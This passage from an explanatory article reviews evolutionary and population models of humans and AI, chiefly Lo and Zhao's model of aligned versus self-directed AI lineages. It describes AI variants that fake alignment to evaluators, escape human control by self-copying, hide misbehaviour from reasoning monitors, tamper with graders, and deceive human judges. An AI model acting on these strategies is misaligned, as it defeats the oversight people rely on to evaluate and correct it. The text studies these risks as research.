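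The difference in speed is a large part of the problem. An AI lineage with a new version every month would go through 300 versions in a human generation of 25 years. A variant that spread by flattering its users could take over long before anyone knew how many grandchildren those users would have, just as green bacteria took over the wells when nobody selected for balance. *Obligate endosymbiosis enables genome expansion during eukaryogenesis*, a model of how complex cells arose, likewise notes that the balance between selection on the inner partner and on the whole depends on how long each takes to reproduce.

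In the third route, illustrated by the family example, AI passes from parents to children as part of how a person develops. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He also thinks the second and third routes could have the same result, with AI that began separate from people becoming as hereditary as AI that began as a family possession.

### Slow families and fast firms

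Rainey wrote in 2023 that such transitions were "imminently realizable". The law might be realizable soon, but its evolutionary effects would be slow. Even with the large difference in the example, the sociable assistant would take about 23 generations, or nearly 600 years, to spread from half of the population to 99 percent. Dependence on AI can grow faster. Many drivers already can't find their way without a phone, but they became dependent within their own lifetimes, without any selection.

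Companies also replace their products long before a child grows up. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-4o after fifteen months. An update that gives every family the same assistant removes the differences that selection would act on. Some inheritance could survive if each new assistant read the notes its predecessor had kept about the family. But the company would decide what the new model did with those notes, and it could delete them.

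The 2026 paper is more cautious than the earlier one. It only clarifies the conditions under which a merger could be recognized and does not predict one, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

Rainey's suggestion about businesses avoids the problem of long human generations. Businesses vary and compete, but they seldom produce new businesses that closely resemble them. AI could change this. For example, a restaurant chain that runs its hiring, shifts and ordering with AI can copy the whole system into a new restaurant, which works much like the old one. The most profitable versions could spread within a few years. Rainey expects such businesses to select, train and keep workers who comply with the AI's routines.

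The restaurant version is much more plausible than the family version, but it is less of a merger. Rainey's definition requires the workers to share the restaurant's reproductive fate, and they don't, because a cook can quit and his children may never work in a restaurant. The evolving unit is a firm that uses people, rather like the companies in Moravec's forecast.

### The junior partner

A merger could leave people with very little independence. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes and cannot live outside the cell. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that parts repeatedly become simpler after a major transition. Rainey warns that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that started the merger will control it. Selection acting on the merged unit would not favor people for having invented AI, and they could end up like mitochondria,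 essential but subordinate.

Hochberg, however, says in the institute's press release that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organization. Those benefits belong to the whole, though, and are little comfort to the parts that lose their autonomy. Mitochondria are extremely successful if we count copies, but few people would accept a similar life in exchange for more descendants.

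Evolution would probably need a very long time to reduce people to that condition, but the law that Rainey describes could restrict them as soon as it took effect. Parents would have to give every child an AI device with contents copied from their own, and they would lose the freedom to refuse whether or not any evolution followed. Rainey also worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what parents pass on so that the algorithms steer children toward its goals.

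## A population model of humans and AI that depend on each other

If people and machines do not merge, they remain two populations that may still need each other. Samuel Butler thought this need would make machines kind. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens by quoting him on this and turns the idea into a mathematical model. Andrew Lo is a financial economist at MIT, where Chaoyi Zhao also works. Their paper is a preprint dated 18 November 2026 and has not been peer-reviewed.

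Butler's reasoning has a gap, because selection favors helping people only if the helpers gain something that other AI systems don't. Suppose one family of AI models spends a tenth of its income on public health. People live longer, so there are more of them to build and repair computers, but they do this for rival models too. The helpful models have paid for a benefit that their rivals get free, so the rivals will outgrow them.

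Lo and Zhao ask when helpful behavior emerges, whether it persists as conditions change, and whether there is enough of it to keep people alive. The last two answers can differ, because helpful behavior can persist indefinitely at a level too low to prevent human extinction.

### Serving people or making copies

The individual in the population model is an AI "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage, such as a family of AI models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle, normally using the parent instance's resources.

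In each generation, an instance does one of two things:

- The aligned action. It spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health, and the rest on making more instances.
- The self-directed action. It spends everything on making more instances.

In this model, an AI instance counts as aligned if it helps people, whatever its goals are. "Alignment" usually means that an AI system has the goals its makers intended. Each instance inherits f, the probability that it takes the aligned action. If a large lineage has an f of 0.3, about 30 percent of its instances help people in any generation.

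The term "self-directed" is broader than it sounds. Instances get their resources partly by earning revenue, so an instance that sells excellent translations and spends all the profit on servers is self-directed.

The instances of a lineage share software and data centers, so one fault can disable them all. To show how many instances may share one system, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. In the model, a fault disables all of a lineage's instances with probability p in each generation. They then leave offspring only if people restore them or they can restore themselves.

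People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they restore only aligned instances. If s is 0.5, they are equally likely to restore either kind.

### Why a mixture grows fastest

Without any other rewards from people, the long-run growth rate of a lineage is

I(f) = p log(hA + hH[fs + (1 − f)(1 − s)]) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc))

- hH is the number of offspring an instance has after a failure if people restore it.
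- hA is the number it has through its own means of recovery.
- m is the number of offspring of a self-directed instance in a normal generation.

The first part of the formula covers generations with a failure, and the second covers normal ones. The formula uses logarithms because a population multiplies from one generation to the next, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. A single generation with no offspring ends the lineage, however well earlier generations did.

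One of the paper's examples sets p at 0.05, c at 0.10, m at 2 and hH at 1, with perfect targeting and no self-restoration. The following table applies these values to 20 generations that include one failure.

| Share of instances serving people | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in a failure | Descendants per starting instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 81,000 |
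| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 98,900 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1 | 70,800 |

A self-directed instance averages 1.9 offspring per generation, compared with 1.76 for an aligned one, but a lineage made up only of self-directed instances dies out at the first failure. Aligned instances serve people, which insures the lineage against such a failure. In this example, the lineage grows fastest when half its instances are aligned.

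The mixture helps only if the instances of a lineage act independently. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite case, in which every instance does the same thing in a given generation, and find that selection then favors either full alignment or none. Copies of one model share the same software, which is a reason to expect them to behave alike as well as fail together. Real lineages probably fall between the two cases, since copies work on different tasks.

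### When helping people stops paying

The share of aligned instances that grows fastest is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. The formula assumes that s is above 0.5. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts the restoration that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

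Selection therefore favors alignment only if people restore the right instances often enough, which with the values in the table means at least 74 percent of the time. The favored share is 38 percent at 90 percent accuracy and 18 percent at 80 percent accuracy. Below 74 percent accuracy, selection favors no alignment, even though the lineage would die without human help.

This kind of accuracy may be hard to achieve, because people restore what they like or what makes them money. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because users were attached to it, which is different from checking that it was good for them.

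Alignment also disappears if a lineage can restore itself too well, so machines could stop benefiting from kindness well before they stopped needing people. In the same example, with perfect targeting, this happens once a lineage can restore itself 53 percent as well as people can. If failures strike in only 2 percent of generations, the limit falls to about 20 percent.

These figures depend on the length of a generation, as Lo and Zhao concede in a footnote. A 5 percent chance of failure per year is about 1.3 percent per quarter. If the service takes a tenth of the resources in each generation, whatever its length, switching from yearly to quarterly generations lowers the upper limit on alignment from 50 percent to 13 percent.

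There is also a less dramatic way to favor alignment, which is for people to reward it in normal times, with money or computing power for instance. Selection favors full alignment if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

where B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal yield. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with accurate targeting in place of kinship. If alignment costs 10 percent and people are 90 percent accurate, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough.

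Such rewards work even if failures are rare and AI can restore itself, as long as people still have something AI systems can use. Most of the paper's later results are for a reward of zero, so they describe the least alignment that selection would favor. The results are pessimistic partly because of this choice, since governments and customers already pay for services they want.

### How the dependence can fade

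Lineages can build their own backup systems instead of serving people. In the example, an instance that devotes a tenth of its yield to people gains one offspring after a failure. If devoting the same tenth to backups would produce slightly more than one, selection switches completely from serving people to building backups, and the aligned share it favors drops from a half to zero.

Alignment can also disappear without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of instances, and a lineage can restore itself 30 percent as well as people can. If the AI population doubles, people can do half as much for each instance, and the figure rises to 60 percent. That exceeds the 53 percent limit, so growth alone removes the incentive to help.

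The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, failures keep reducing the number of AI instances, and each surviving instance may again get enough human help for alignment to be an advantage.

### Why people may stop checking

Somebody has to make the effort to find out which AI systems deserve restoration. The resulting good behavior may benefit everyone, including people who never checked. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to supply too little of it because they can enjoy it without contributing.

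Lo and Zhao model humans and AI that depend on each other, with two inherited types of people. Targeting people direct their help, which lowers their reproductive success, and the others help at random. If both types benefit equally, targeting people have fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and then the alignment they supported disappears too.

If people who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many of them there are. With the values in the table, and assuming they never make a mistake, about 49 percent of people must target before selection favors any alignment. Below that level, targeting brings them a loss and no benefit. Well above it, the private benefit can exceed the loss, and targeting can spread to everyone. In between, the result may depend on how quickly AI becomes important to people's lives.

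The incentive problem is real, but inheritance represents it poorly. Suppose targeting lowered a family's growth by 1 percent per generation (an invented figure). People who target would then take about 220 generations, or some 5,500 years, to fall from half the population to a tenth. People can stop checking much sooner because they are busy. They can also solve the problem without any evolution by paying inspectors out of taxes, as they do for food safety. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real responses depend on institutions the model leaves out.

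### Enough help to survive

To find out whether people survive, the model needs an equation for human numbers. In slightly simplified notation, it is

human growth = g + E[fb − (1 − f)d]

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit of aligned activity and d is the damage from self-directed activity. E measures AI's influence on people and increases with the number of AI instances per person.

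As AI becomes very common, the human population will fall unless a certain minimum share of AI instances is aligned. If AI's influence has no upper limit, this share is d/(b + d). For example, if the damage d is half the benefit b, a third of instances must be aligned.

This can be much stricter than the condition for any alignment to exist. If AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, and the other values are those in the table, selection favors some alignment when people's accuracy is above 79 percent, but it favors the required third only above 94 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, 26 percent of instances keep serving people, and the human population still falls towards zero.

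Those results apply when AI could outgrow humanity without any human help. If targeting is accurate enough in that case, both populations grow forever.

Each population can also cause the other to grow or shrink. Suppose that more people can provide better restoration, and that a repair such as a software patch benefits every AI instance at once. Growth in the human population then makes alignment more valuable to AI, which helps the human population grow further. If the human population shrinks, alignment becomes less valuable to AI, which leads to further decline.

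Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this feedback from a single starting point, changing only the timing of the failures. In 52 percent of them, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations, after which human growth is guaranteed in the model. Early AI failures can help people in the long run. In one of the runs that reached the required alignment, AI failed five times in the first human generation, which slowed it down and gave the human population time to grow. In a run that ended badly, AI failed only once in that generation.

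The model best supports Butler's claim when AI can't restore itself at all. If self-directed AI reduces the human population, fewer people are left to repair it, so the next failures shrink the AI population. AI's influence then weakens and the human population recovers. The proof shows that human numbers can't settle at zero, assuming AI's influence has a limit and restoration fails when people are gone.

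This protection comes from AI's vulnerability, though, not from kindness, and human numbers can fall a long way before it takes effect. The simulations keep both populations above zero no matter how small they get, but a real population of a few dozen people might never recover.

### Penalties and appearances

People don't have to wait for failures, since they can now decide which AI systems to copy. Lo and Zhao represent this control as a penalty that removes part of the offspring of any instance an evaluator judges to be self-directed. They compare four inherited types:

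- Self-directed instances ignore the penalty.
- Compliant instances serve people, at a cost of 10 percent of their yield.
- Display instances are self-directed but spend 15 percent on appearing aligned.
- Escape instances spend 20 percent on copying themselves outside human control.

The evaluator misjudges one in ten instances, whether self-directed or compliant. The table shows how many offspring each type has relative to a self-directed instance that receives no penalty.

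| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 percent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 percent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Self-direction is the most successful when the penalty is below about 12 percent, compliance when it is between about 12 and 56 percent, and display when it is higher. Display does best at high penalties because the evaluator sometimes punishes compliant instances by mistake, and these punishments then harm them more than pretending would.

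Some evidence suggests that penalties can have this effect. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that strong penalties for misbehavior visible in a model's written reasoning led the model to hide the misbehavior instead of giving it up. Lo and Zhao also mention that in OpenAI's July 2026 test, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

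But severe penalties can work in the model if the evaluator is accurate enough. If it misjudged one instance in twenty instead of one in ten, compliance would win at every penalty above about 11 percent, including a total ban on copying. The upper limit also depends on the assumption that display always works. Improving evaluation would therefore help more than compromising on the size of the penalty.

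Evaluation also requires people who can manage without AI. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that staying independent reduces people's offspring by 30 percent, but that only independent people have offspring when AI fails seriously. If there are 50 AI generations per human generation and AI fails seriously in one of every 100 AI generations, selection keeps everyone independent. If it fails in one of every 500, selection keeps about a third of people independent, which is less than the 40 percent needed for control in their example. Very reliable AI could therefore weaken human control because people would no longer need to be able to manage without it.

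The numbers are again illustrative, and the assumption that dependent people have no children during a failure is extreme.

### After the controls end

Controls can produce a population of aligned AI, but selection continues after the controls end. Suppose that alignment reduces fitness by 5 percent, people restore instances at random and failures are rare. Over 50 AI generations, or one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 percent of its initial value.

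The decline can be much slower if people keep targeting their help. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. The aligned share still averaged at least 87 percent during the first human generation after controls ended, but the long-run shares were 48, 38 and 20 percent. Getting close to those levels typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year.

A slow decline would give people time to act, but they could also conclude that nothing was wrong. After 25 years, the case that ends at 20 percent would look safe, even though 20 percent is below the third that the paper's example requires.

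These timings assume that AI changes only as some existing variants outgrow others. But a developer can retrain a model in one cycle and change its behavior, for better or worse, more than centuries of such selection would. If the controls had eliminated every self-directed variant, selection alone could not bring one back, though a new mutation or a careless developer could.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

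No data determine any of the model's main values. Nobody has a record of failures that disabled whole AI lineages until someone restored them, so even p is a guess. Lo and Zhao therefore describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

A test of how much the values matter used 400,000 random combinations drawn from ranges meant to be illustrative, with no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favored enough alignment to meet the required share in only 2.4 percent of them. Making any one of four ranges more favorable raised this to between 5.5 and 20 percent, and making all four more favorable raised it to 99.7 percent. With the original ranges and a reward of 20 percent, it was 36 percent.

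The 2.4 percent depends on the chosen ranges, so it is not humanity's chance of survival. Nor would misalignment necessarily mean extinction, because the model's results suggest that AI couldn't drive people to extinction with no self-restoration. The comparison does show that alignment by insurance alone requires several conditions to be met at once, and that direct rewards make alignment much easier.

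The equation for human growth is the weakest part of the model. It assumes that self-directed activity harms people, without explaining how. The profitable translation service would count as harmful even if its customers loved it. The equation also treats faster population growth as the benefit of AI, so an AI that made everyone richer could look harmful, because people in rich countries tend to have fewer children. Unlike the usual competition equations, this one has no carrying capacity, and it doesn't include any food, land or energy that people and AI both need. It can therefore show how a given amount of harm would affect human numbers, but not whether AI would cause that harm.

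The reasoning about selection is more secure, because it builds on earlier work by Lo and Thomas Brennan and the paper includes full proofs. Lo and Zhao disclose that ChatGPT and Claude helped extend the model, derive several results and prepare drafts. They reviewed this work and take responsibility for it, but independent mathematicians should still check the proofs.

### Other models from 2026

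Before Lo and Zhao, *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) modeled people and AI as partners whose mutualism depends on governance. Its simulations track human viability, AI development, governance and conflict over time. The "coexistence index" reaches 0.991 with moderate governance but falls to 0.320 without governance, when AI dominates.

Excessive governance prevents domination but scores only 0.352, partly because the index counts a high level of AI development as part of coexistence. Even a society content to hold AI back would get a low score.

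Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 starting points. Of these, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI and 7 percent to a state in which neither side gained much. Most of the bad outcomes began with highly developed AI. As in Lo and Zhao's paper, the values aren't based on data, so the percentages don't show how likely each outcome is in reality. The main difference is that Chakraborty assumes cooperation and asks whether the system is stable, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether a lineage that cooperates would survive competition from one that doesn't.

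*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) combines bargaining theory with the biology of mutualism and reaches a conclusion close to Lo and Zhao's. Under its definition, mutualism lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI. It argues that as AI becomes far more capable than people, exchange alone can't sustain mutualism, and AI must also stay aligned. This requires people to punish misaligned variants reliably. Lo and Zhao's penalty results suggest why reliable punishment matters more than severe punishment.

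Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI that designs its own successors and leaves out the size of the human population. He represents possible programs as a tree in which each program leads to new ones and none ever returns to an earlier form. The programs determine what their successors are like, but people still act as breeders by deciding how much computing power each one gets.

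A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose one program leaves three successors, each of which leaves one, and so on. Another leaves one successor, which leaves two, each of which leaves two, and so on. In the tenth generation, the first program has 3 descendants and the second has 512. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of such a line its lineage exponent.

He finds that success does not necessarily increase over time, because programs may design worse successors. But it does rise to the highest level the programs can reach if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

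If a program receives computing power for its real ability and extra for deceiving human judges, selection favors both ability and deception. This counts against the idea that human-controlled selection is enough to keep AI honest, because people control the computing power throughout this model.

Harris suggests rewarding programs for objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human opinion. That would remove the direct reward for flattering a judge, but an automatic test can also miss what it is meant to catch, as Ofria's speed test did in Avida. A program can do well at its task and still harm people in ways the task doesn't measure. Harris shows that if there is no limit to how much harm a program can do, the result can be catastrophic even when success reaches its maximum.
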